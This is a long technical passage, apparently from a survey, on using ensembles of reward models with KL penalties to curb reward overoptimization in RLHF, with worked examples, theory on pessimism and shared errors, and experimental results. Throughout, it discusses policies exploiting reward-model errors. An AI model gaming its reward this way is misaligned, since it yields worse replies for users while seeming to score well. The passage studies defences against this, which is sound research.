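The alternative is to normalise scores after training, as Christiano and colleagues did before averaging. For each member, the developer subtracts its average score over a set of replies and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. The division gives all members a similar spread. Without it, a member with a wide spread would tend to give the lowest score in the ensemble to any reply it rates below its own average. But subtracting one average per member removes only the part of the constant that is the same for all prompts. To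 remove the rest, the developer would have to generate and score several replies to each prompt and subtract a separate average for each.

Normalising also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. A developer who rescales the members' scores has to choose β again.

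### Combining the scores

The members' scores for one reply are r₁ to r_k, with mean r̄ and variance s² = (1/k) Σ(r_i − r̄)². The table applies the usual formulas to two invented sets of scores. In the first, four members give the reply a high score and one gives it a low score (1.4, 0.9, 1.2, −0.3 and 1.1). In the second, only one member gives a high score (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0 and 3.0).

| Aggregation | Formula | One low score | One high score |
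| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | min_i r_i | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Mean | r̄ | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Median | middle score | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | r̄ − s | 0.26 | −0.42 |
| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 | r̄ − λs² | 0.68 | 0.07 |

With mean aggregation, a policy can still gain by exploiting one member's error, although with five members it gains only a fifth of that error. The median discards a single outlying score whether it is high or low, whereas the minimum discards the high one but uses the low one as the ensemble's reward.

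The two penalties on disagreement treat high and low outliers alike. In the second case, subtracting the standard deviation gives −0.42, which is lower than any member's score. Variance is in squared points, so doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. λ therefore has to change with the scale of the scores. Coste and colleagues consider the lack of such a setting to tune a major advantage of the minimum.

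### One training step

The policy generates a reply to a prompt from the training set, and each member scores the finished text. In the first set of scores from the table, the minimum is −0.3. If the trained policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to produce this reply, the log ratio is 3.0. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty deducts another 0.3 points, leaving a final reward of −0.6.

If PPO's predicted reward for this prompt was 0.2, the update makes the reply less likely. With mean aggregation, the final reward would be 0.56, which is above that prediction, so the update would make the reply more likely. Coste and colleagues collected 256 replies at a time, went over each batch four times, and trained for 3,000 steps in most experiments.

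The ensemble members stay frozen during policy training. PPO uses only the final reward value, not its gradient with respect to the text, so it doesn't matter that the minimum can switch abruptly from one member to another. Best-of-n ranks the n replies by their aggregated score and needs no KL term, because n limits the divergence.

Because the ensemble changes only the reward, the closed form for the optimal policy still holds with min_i r_i in place of r. In the earlier example with three replies, a single reward model gave the exploit 3 points, and at β = 0.5 the optimal policy chose it 72% of the time. If a second member agrees about the other two replies but gives the exploit −1, the optimal policy at the same β chooses the exploit less than 0.1% of the time and the good reply 42% of the time. Expected true reward rises from −1.32 to 0.42. If the second member also gives the exploit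 3 points, the optimal policy stays the same, and only a larger β can make the exploit less likely.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, take the KL term out of the reward and penalise the square of the log ratio separately. They point out that the KL deduction for a single reply becomes a bonus when the trained policy is less likely than the reference policy to produce that reply. A poor reply can then receive a bonus on top of a mistakenly high score. This affects individual updates rather than the overall objective, because the average deduction over the policy's replies is never negative. The reward becomes the ensemble members' mean score minus a multiple of their standard deviation, measured relative to the average standard deviation on earlier replies.

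### The cost of several reward models, and cheaper designs

An ensemble of k full reward models takes k times the memory and computation of a single model, both to train and to score each reply. According to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, one reward model based on Gemma-2B occupies about 9.34 GB on disk, so five would need about 47 GB. PPO also has to keep the policy and the reference policy in memory. Running time need not grow as fast, because the members can run in parallel, and each scores a finished reply in one pass, while the policy generates it token by token.

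The amount of compute an ensemble adds depends on the size of its members. In their main experiments, Coste and colleagues used reward models of 44 million parameters with a policy of 1.4 billion, so the five members together were less than a sixth the size of the policy. With their largest reward models, of 1.3 billion parameters each, the ensemble was more than four times the size of the policy. They argue that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model still takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. This argument does not apply to members that are pretrained separately, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained models for others to use.

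A developer could also use the same memory for a single larger reward model. *Analyzing Bagging Methods for Language Models* (Islam, Khosla and colleagues, 2022) compared bagged ensembles with single language models of about the same total size, from 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On language-understanding tasks, the ensembles did at best about as well as the single models. The study did not test reward models and mainly measured accuracy, but it suggests that the reason to use an ensemble is the information in its members' disagreement.

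*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reduces the memory and computation an ensemble needs by having its members share one network, the backbone. The backbone converts a prompt and reply into a list of features, and several linear heads each turn those features into a score. The reward is the lowest score. A linear head has only one weight per feature, so extra heads take up almost no memory, and the backbone processes each reply only once. Ahmed and colleagues used three heads and trained the backbone along with them. But if the backbone fails to represent some difference between two replies, no head's score can reflect it.

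Freezing the backbone further reduces the compute needed for training, but it also gives less reason to rely on different seeds for diversity. Fitting a linear head to fixed features with the Bradley-Terry formula is a convex problem, so different starting points do not lead to separate solutions. The heads then differ only where training stopped early or where the comparisons leave some weights undetermined. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider bagging a good source of diversity for models of this kind, so training the heads on different comparisons may make more sense here than for full reward models.

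Networks can also share their early layers and branch later. Lee and colleagues found that sharing the first layer or two could improve accuracy in image classifiers. Dropout needs only one network. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes a version that randomly switches off parts of the last layer, scores the same input several times, and treats the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty.

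Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets members differ in every layer while storing only one full network. Each member keeps the pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small correction BA to it. If W₀ is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has about 66,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀. This saves memory but not much scoring time, because the corrections change the activations inside the network, so each member has to process the reply separately.

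Every B starts at zero, so all the members begin as the same network apart from their heads. Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, so they added a term to the training objective to make the members differ more. They stack the members' A matrices vertically. The stack has rank r if the matrices are identical and rank k·r if all their rows are independent. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so they increase the ratio of the sum of the stack's singular values to the square root of the sum of their squares. Using a ratio prevents training from raising the measure just by making the weights larger.

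Different matrices do not guarantee useful differences in the scores. Zhai and colleagues fit the members' average score to the comparisons rather than fitting each member separately. If one member's score for a reply rises and another's falls by the same amount, the fit does not change. Some of the disagreement between members may reflect these offsetting differences rather than a gap in the comparisons.

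## What taking the minimum guarantees and what it costs, in theory

If at least one ensemble member scores a reply no higher than its true reward, the minimum score is no higher than the true reward either, however wrong the other members are. Coste and colleagues conclude that training on the minimum will not lead to overoptimization as long as one member does not overestimate the true reward.

The condition applies to each reply separately, so different members can meet it for different replies. The members' scores and the true reward must also share a zero point.

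### What follows if the condition holds

Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the average minimum score less the KL penalty. If the condition holds for every reply, the average minimum score is a lower limit on the average true reward. The reference policy incurs no penalty, and π̂ does at least as well as the reference policy on the combined objective, so

E_π̂[r*] ≥ E_π̂[min_i r_i] ≥ E_ref[min_i r_i] + β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref).

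Training can therefore reduce the true reward by no more than the amount by which the minimum understated the reference policy's own replies.

This is weaker than Coste and colleagues' conclusion. Suppose one reply is truly worth 5 points but has a minimum score of 0, and another is truly worth 1 point and has a minimum score of 1. The minimum doesn't overstate either reply, but training still moves the policy from the better one to the worse one, so the proxy reward rises by one point while the true reward falls by four. The condition rules out gains in proxy reward that come from overstated replies, but the policy can still lose quality by moving away from replies that the minimum understates.

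### Two members and three replies

In the earlier example, the ordinary reply A, the good reply G and the exploit E have true rewards of 0, 1 and −2. The table shows the optimal policy's expected true reward at β = 0.5 for three pairs of ensemble members.

| Member 1's scores (A, G, E) | Member 2's scores (A, G, E) | True reward with the minimum | True reward with the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
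| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, −1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the members disagree about the exploit. The mean gives it 1 point, the same as the good reply, and the policy still chooses it 4.5% of the time. The minimum's advantage grows with the error. If member 1 gave the exploit 9 points instead of 3, the true reward would be −1.88 with the mean and still 0.42 with the minimum.

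Even member 2's score of −1 for the exploit is one point too high, so the condition for the guarantee fails. Taking the minimum still works because it ranks the exploit below both other replies. A bad reply does little harm if it scores well below the rest, even when its score is too high.

Removing the exploit also lets the developer weaken the KL penalty. Halving β to 0.25 raises the true reward from 0.42 to 0.85 with the minimum, but lowers it from −1.32 to −1.99 with member 1 alone. The main theoretical reason to combine the two defences is that the minimum removes errors that the members do not share, so the penalty can be weak enough to allow real improvement.

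When both members make the same error, as in the second row, the minimum and the mean are equally useless.

The third row shows the drawback of improving only where the members agree. Both members score the exploit low, but member 2 does not score G above A. If it had scored G correctly, the true reward would have been 0.42 under either rule. The mean still gives G half a point more than A, and halving β brings the true reward back to 0.42. The minimum gives G and A the same score, so the true reward stays at about 0.09 however small β becomes.

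### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Taking the minimum is a form of pessimism, an idea from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed record of past actions and rewards and cannot try new actions. A pessimistic method reduces each estimated value by an allowance for how wrong the estimate might be. Training against frozen reward models resembles offline learning because no new human judgements correct a score that is too high.

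A short argument shows why this can help. Write F(π) for a policy's average true reward less its KL penalty. If the minimum never overstates a reply, then for every policy π,

F(π̂) ≥ F(π) − E_π[r* − min_i r_i].

This holds because F(π̂) is at least π̂'s value on the combined objective, which is at least π's value on it, and π's value is the right-hand side. If π is the best available policy, the loss from training on the minimum is at most the average amount by which the minimum understates the reward of that policy's replies. The members therefore need to score good replies accurately, and on bad replies at least one of them must not overestimate the reward.

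Jin, Yang and Wang make the allowance explicit in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) by defining an uncertainty quantifier, a function that with high probability is at least as large as the estimation error. They use it to bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. In one of their constructions, an action that never appears in the data has an allowance at least as large as the most it could earn.

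A reward-model ensemble has no such property. Its members can all give similar scores to a reply unlike any in the training comparisons if they extrapolate in the same way. The theoretical guarantees of pessimism therefore apply to the minimum only if the spread of the scores is wide enough to cover the real error.

An allowance can also be too large. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) finds that a penalty that depends only on how often an action appears in the data is too conservative and reduces accuracy. It replaces this penalty with one that uses the observed standard deviation. A developer who takes the minimum can change the degree of pessimism only by changing the ensemble.

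Even a well-chosen allowance may not always help. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), pessimism does better when the data often include good actions, but it is not known whether it beats optimism in every case. For a language model, the comparisons must likewise contain enough good replies for the ensemble members to recognise one. Pessimism is least attractive when labellers rarely saw replies like the best ones.

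### Shared errors and separate errors

The inequality above assumes that the members never all overstate the same reply. To see how likely that is, it helps to split their errors into two parts, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) do in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each member's score for a reply is

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the reply's true quality, c is an error that all members share, and u_j is member j's own error. The minimum is then q + c plus the lowest of the u_j. The shared error passes through untouched, and so it does with the mean, the median or any other weighted average whose weights add up to one.

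Suppose the members' own errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The average position and the variance of their minimum depend on the number of members:

| Members | Average minimum of own errors | Variance of the minimum | Variance of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.56 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

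With five members and no shared error, the minimum overstates a reply's reward by more than one point about once in 10,000 replies, because all five members would have to overstate it by that much. The mean does so about once in 79 replies, and a single model about once in six. But the minimum understates the reward by more than one point 58% of the time, compared with about 1% for the mean.

Much of that understatement is harmless. If the members' own errors have the same spread on every reply, the minimum deducts 1.16 points from each reply on average. Lowering every score by the same amount does not change the optimal policy. But the variation around that average is more than twice as large for the minimum as for the mean, which makes the minimum a noisier estimate of quality.

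Suppose true quality also has a standard deviation of one point. With this noise, best-of-n selection by a single model's score achieves about 71% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would give. Selecting by the mean of five members achieves 91%, and selecting by their minimum achieves roughly 83%. With errors of this kind, taking the minimum is better than using one model but worse than averaging.

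The minimum has an advantage over the mean only if the members disagree more about some replies than about others. With five members and normally distributed errors, the minimum is on average the mean minus 1.16 standard deviations of the members' individual errors. If that standard deviation is 0.5 on familiar replies and 2 on unfamiliar ones, the average deduction is about 0.6 points for the familiar replies and 2.3 for the unfamiliar ones. The difference of 1.7 points discourages the policy from moving towards replies on which the members disagree.

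Taking the minimum targets exploitation better than the KL penalty does, because it deducts less from a rare reply when all members score it consistently. But members can also disagree about an original and excellent reply. The minimum then lowers that reply's score just as it would an exploit's, and by the same amount if the disagreement is equally large.

Shared errors quickly weaken the guarantee. If the five members' errors are independent and symmetric, each member overestimates a given reply's reward half the time, and all five do so one time in 32. If the members also share an error c with the same normal distribution as each member's own error u_j, all five overestimate the reward when −c is lower than every u_j. Since −c and the five u_j are six independent draws from the same distribution, this happens one time in six. With ten members, the chance is still one in 11, compared with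 about one in 1,000 without a shared error. Training also favors replies with high minimum scores, so unanimous overestimates will be more common among the policy's replies than among random ones.

### A formula between the minimum and the mean

The minimum and the mean are the two ends of a range. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for a reply as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

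r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r/β) and renormalising, which shifts weight towards low rewards. The policy's solution has the same form but shifts weight towards replies with high rewards.

For an ensemble, p gives each of the k members' scores a probability of 1/k, so

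r̃ = −β log[ (1/k) Σ exp(−r_i/β) ].

As β grows, the KL penalty keeps the adversary's distribution closer to p, and r̃ tends to the mean. As β falls towards zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ tends to the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β). This is variance-penalised aggregation with λ = 1/(2β), so the KL coefficient would also set the penalty on disagreement.

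The table shows the results of the exact formula and the normal approximation for the two sets of scores from the earlier comparison of aggregation rules. The set with a single low score had a mean of 0.86 and a minimum of −0.30, and the set with a single high score had a mean of 0.72 and a minimum of 0.00.

| β | One low score: exact | One low score: normal formula | One high score: exact | One high score: normal formula |
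| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | −0.14 | −0.95 | 0.12 | −5.83 |
| 0.01 | −0.28 | −17.26 | 0.02 | −64.76 |

When β is small, the normal formula can give a value far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. With two members, the formula falls below the lower score whenever the two scores differ by more than 4β, which is 0.04 points at β = 0.01.

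They nevertheless recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles. The exact formula is biased upwards when it relies on few members, and at small β a single low score can dominate it. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a few members, with a relative error of about 71% for five. The normal formula divides the variance by 2β, so errors in the variance have a larger effect on the result when β is small.

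Using the same coefficient for the adversary and the KL penalty is doubtful, because the KL coefficient controls how far the policy may move from the reference policy, while the adversary's controls how much to distrust the reward. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two "need not coincide" and say that they tie them for simplicity. Yet they also present λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default, which overstates the case for an assumption made for convenience.

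Tying the penalty on disagreement to β has some justification, because a weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further from familiar replies, where more caution about the reward seems sensible. But a developer may choose β for reasons unrelated to the reward model's accuracy, such as keeping the replies varied. Changing β would then also change the penalty on disagreement, even though the ensemble members were just as reliable as before.

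The rule also conflicts with settings researchers have used. Coste and colleagues combined λ = 0.5 with β = 0.01, for which the rule prescribes λ = 50. At that value, a standard deviation of 0.2 points between members reduces the reward by two points. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for members whose spread does not match their real uncertainty. That is plausible, but their paper reports no experiments, so it does not show that policies trained with the prescribed value do better.

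With the coefficients tied, the exact formula is closer to the minimum than you would expect from its two limits. It lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β log k. The policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r̃/β), so this multiplier is between one and k times what it would be under the minimum. With five members, the relative odds of two replies therefore differ from those under the minimum by at most a factor of five, which at β = 0.01 is equivalent to a reward difference of only 0.016 points.

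If the adversary has its own coefficient τ, separate from the policy's β, then a minimum-reward ensemble with a KL penalty is the limit as τ goes to zero, at whatever β the developer chooses. The formula therefore includes the combined objective as a special case, but does not show that τ should be close to zero.

In a Bayesian treatment, the same uncertainty raises the effective reward instead of lowering it. If we again take exp(r/β) as the probability that a reply is "optimal" and average it over the possible rewards, the effective reward becomes +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. In the example where one member gives the exploit 3 points and the other −1, the policy at β = 0.5 would choose the exploit 56% of the time, with an expected true reward of −0.94.

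A developer who wants only the highest expected reward would use neither version. Expected reward is linear in the score, so the mean would be the right choice if the members were a fair sample of what the true reward might be, given everything the developer knew. Taking the minimum makes sense only if the developer is averse to bad outcomes or doubts that the ensemble is such a sample. The second reason seems more important here, because members trained on the same comparisons from the same starting model may well not be a fair sample.

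### What the scores cannot reveal

The same dependence between members limits how much an ensemble can learn by adding more of them. Suppose every member's total error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²/k_eff, where

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Afrin and Shihab use this as an effective ensemble size. Five members with uncorrelated errors count as five, but at a correlation of 0.25 they count as 2.5, at 0.5 as 1.7 and at 0.9 as 1.1. The effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand members count as fewer than two independent ones. In an audit of real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective size of about 1.5 for a panel of four.

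The number applies to the accuracy of the mean. The shared error similarly limits the accuracy of the minimum, but adding members also increases the average deduction.

Disagreement between members is a poor guide to this problem because it measures only the errors they don't share. In the model with a shared error, the expected variance between five members' scores is 0.8 · Var(u), while the variance of the mean's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/5. An ensemble with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1 has an expected disagreement of only 0.08 and an error variance of 1.02. Another with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 2 has an expected disagreement of 1.6 and an error variance of 0.4. The first ensemble's members agree more, but their mean score is less accurate. This may be one reason for the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving measured between disagreement and error.

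Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared error. Take any function h that assigns a number to each reply and averages zero over the replies. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

r_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h).

The members of an ensemble can give a reply the same scores whether they are right about it or all overrate it by five points. The minimum, the variance and any detector trained on the scores must then give the same result in both cases.

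In the three-reply example, if two members both give the exploit 3 points, their agreement is no evidence about whether it is worth 3 points or −2. Moya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about an automatic checker's verdicts. A developer needs either assumptions about what kinds of errors are likely or a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble.

Such a measurement introduces its own errors. If a separate judge supplies the quality estimate and its random errors have variance τ², then subtracting its scores from the members' scores adds τ² to every estimated error variance and to every covariance between members. The judge's errors therefore look like an error that the members share. Disagreement between the members does not change, so it cannot be used to distinguish the judge's errors from shared ones.

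Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The developer estimates the members' errors once with each judge and takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates. Each judge's noise appears in only one set, so it cancels out on average. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, the covariance stayed within 0.002 of that value at every noise level tested. Two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, so Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the two judges work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a learned judge.

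### Guarantees for search and for larger ensembles

Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage that best-of-n can do, assuming that the members' joint errors have tails no fatter than a normal distribution's. Let v be the variance parameter for the error of the ensemble's average score. Apart from a constant that is the same for every reply to a prompt, the expected overstatement of the selected reply's quality is at most √(2v log n). On average, the selected reply is truly worse than the best of the n draws by at most twice that amount.

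For a thousand draws and errors with a standard deviation of one point, the limit on overstatement is 3.7 points for a single model. It falls to 1.7 points for the average of five members with independent errors, but only to 2.9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, so going from a thousand draws to a million increases it by about 40%.

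The theorem covers averages with fixed weights. The minimum puts all the weight on whichever member gives the lowest score, so its weights vary with the scores and the theorem does not apply directly. The limit on overstatement still holds because the minimum is never above the mean. The limit on lost quality does not carry over, because a single member that greatly underrates the best reply can prevent it from being selected, and the variance of the average error does not measure how often this happens.

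Another of their results applies to any aggregation rule the developer fixes in advance, including the minimum. It requires bounded scores and two outside quality measures whose errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's. With 80 pairs of replies to grade-school mathematics problems, the resulting limits were too loose to be informative. Afrin and Shihab estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

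The bounds are harder to apply to policy training than to best-of-n. They extend to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if, given those scores, the errors remain centred on zero and equally well behaved. Training with PPO could easily break this condition, because each update makes replies with overstated scores more likely. Afrin and Shihab do not claim that their guarantee holds for PPO.

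*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyses the KL-penalised policy directly. It assumes that the ensemble members are independent draws from some training process, that all scores are bounded, and that the members are right on average about every reply. Under these assumptions, as the number of members k grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their mean approaches that of the policy trained on perfect scores. The expected gap is at most of order 1/√k, so using four times as many members halves the bound.

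The proof has two steps. Averaging k independent, unbiased scores reduces the typical error to the error of a single member divided by √k. A second inequality limits how much a given error can change the policy's result:

gap in true reward ≤ (W/β) · SD(r*) · (typical error of the mean score),

where SD(r*) is the standard deviation of true reward under the reference policy and W limits how far training can multiply a reply's probability. If all rewards lie between −B and B, W is at most exp(2B/β).

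This makes the guarantee depend heavily on the KL penalty. For B = 1, that limit makes the factor W/β about 109 at β = 0.5 and nearly five billion at β = 0.1. If the true reward's standard deviation and a single member's typical error are both half a point, the bound at β = 0.5 exceeds two points, the largest possible gap, until the ensemble has nearly 190 members. The real gap may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees little for five members and a weak penalty. The theorem also concerns the optimal policy, and in the paper's own experiments PPO gained much less reward than was theoretically attainable at each KL divergence.

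Under the same assumptions, adding members moves each reply's minimum towards the lowest score the training process could give it, so the minimum does not in general converge in a similar way. The resulting deduction is the same for every reply, and does no harm, if every reply has the same range of possible errors. But if the range is wider for some good replies, a larger ensemble penalises them more without becoming more accurate about them.

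Assuming that the members are right on average also rules out shared error. If the members share an error c, their mean approaches q + c, and the policy approaches the one that is optimal for that wrong reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave this kind of systematic bias to future work.

They do describe one way such a bias could arise. Suppose the candidate replies to a prompt fall into two groups, such as refusals and attempts to help, and labellers compare replies only within a group. Adding any constant to all the scores in one group then leaves the Bradley-Terry formula's fit to the data unchanged. The developer can learn from the comparisons which refusals and which attempts are better, but not whether to prefer refusing or helping.

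An ensemble will reveal this gap only if its members fill it differently. The centring penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use could make such differences less likely, because every member would tend to score the two groups at about the same level, even if people would strongly prefer one.

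## Simulations in which a large reward model stands in for people

Using human judges to track true reward during training would take a very large number of labels, because policies often differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward in their simulation.

### How the gold model works

Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model by OpenAI. A GPT-3 policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest and optimised policies against the proxies with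 best-of-n and PPO.

Each gold score takes only one pass through a network, so researchers can collect far more scores than human labellers could provide. Coste and colleagues later used the same design, and in one of their experiments the policy wrote 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating these 12.5 million replies and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took about 700 GPU-hours.

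One large set of replies is enough to estimate the result of best-of-n for every smaller n. Sort N replies to a prompt by proxy score, from lowest to highest. The reply in position i is the best of a randomly chosen group of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The other n − 1 replies in the group must come from the i − 1 replies with lower scores. Weighting each reply's gold score by this probability gives the expected gold score of best-of-n. With three replies and n = 2, for example, the top reply has a weight of 2/3, the middle one 1/3 and the lowest one zero.

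Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe how gold reward changes with the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gold reward = d(a − b·log d).

The initial policy's average gold reward is set at zero. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall; the constant a mainly governs the early rise and b the later decline. (Gao and colleagues write these constants as α and β, but their β is not the KL coefficient.) Gold reward returns to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak under the best-of-n formula, and about 7.4 times under the PPO formula.

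The best-of-n formula, chosen using results up to n = 1,000, predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

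The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and replaces gold scores with win rates judged by GPT-4. The PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

### A KL penalty that acts like early stopping

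Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in one set of PPO runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy was the same whatever the coefficient. They call this effect "akin to early stopping", because a developer could reach the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping sooner.

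The paper's summary lists this result under the heading "KL penalty ineffectiveness", which is easy to misread. The penalty did not raise the best gold reward the policy could reach in these runs, but a penalty that keeps the policy from moving further also keeps it from getting worse.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two rewards, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments.

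The result fits the closed-form solution, in which raising β weakens the effects of true reward and error in the same proportion. But Gao and colleagues warn that it could be "particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the initial policy, even when β is zero. This indirect restraint seemed to lead to less exploitation than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a KL penalty can amount to early stopping, but not that it always does.

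### The first ensemble experiments

The claim that a minimum-reward ensemble works well with a small KL penalty comes from experiments that Coste and colleagues published in 2023. They rebuilt the gold-model design with openly available models. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies were Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. It came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF.

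Coste and colleagues first trained the policy and the proxies on 10,000 demonstrations. The policy then generated two replies to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled which was better. They trained five proxies, differing only in random seed, on these labels to form the ensemble. They also made a noisy version of the data by reversing a random 25% of the labels, because human labellers typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time.

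With single reward models, they reproduced the patterns Gao and colleagues had found for model size and amount of data. The reproduction matters because the earlier experiments used OpenAI's private models.

#### Best-of-n

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats by the usual formula. With members of 44 million parameters, all three ways of combining the scores did better than the average single member. The results section reports gains in final gold score of up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, though the abstract gives the largest gain as 70%. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under mean aggregation but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

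These percentages may overstate the gain because they depend on the zero point of the gold scores, which is arbitrary. Win rates avoid this problem. With noisy labels, the reply chosen by the minimum had a higher gold score than the one chosen by a single member 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the mean and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The three ensemble rules had a consistent but moderate advantage over one model, and their win rates were almost the same.

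The runs with clean labels are also a weak test of whether an ensemble prevents exploitation. Coste and colleagues report that overoptimization was difficult to observe with best-of-n unless they added noise to the labels, because it was impractical to make n large enough.

Some of the single reward models were much more robust than others, but their accuracy on held-out data did not show which. The member with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This is a good practical reason to use an ensemble, because a developer could not have used validation loss to identify a member that would have been safe on its own.

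#### PPO

After 3,000 PPO steps without a KL penalty, optimizing the ensemble's minimum or using the variance penalty gave higher gold scores and less exploitation than optimizing the mean or a single model, but some exploitation remained. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it, with no notable loss of gold reward.

A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed β = 0.2 to eliminate exploitation, and the final gold score was then much lower. For a reply whose log ratio between the trained and reference policies is 20 nats, the penalty deducts 0.2 points from the reward at β = 0.01 and four points at β = 0.2.

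At every KL penalty weight β that Coste and colleagues tried, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising variance across the ensemble matched or beat the average single reward model, and the advantage was largest when β was small. This comparison is the main experimental support for combining an ensemble with a KL penalty, and it agrees with the theoretical case for weakening the KL penalty once an ensemble is in place.

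For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the β that led to its best final gold score. For the single model with noisy labels, this was 0.01 rather than 0.2. Over 3,000 steps, the single model therefore scored higher when the penalty allowed some exploitation than when it prevented all of it. The mean did best at β = 0.1, which suggests that it needed a stronger penalty than the minimum did.

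A developer without a gold model could not choose β in this way. The ratio of 20 to 1 depends on which values the researchers tried, the scale of the rewards and the length of training, so it is not a general rule. The main PPO comparison averaged results over three random seeds, and the other PPO experiments used one each.

Most of the PPO runs stayed below a KL distance of 150, but this number is not comparable with the 8.4 nats for best-of-n, because Coste and colleagues estimated the PPO distance as half the average squared log ratio. This estimate is never negative and varies less between samples than the direct estimate, but it is close to the KL divergence only when the two policies are similar. If every reply had a log ratio of 20, the KL divergence would be 20 nats and the estimate would be 200.

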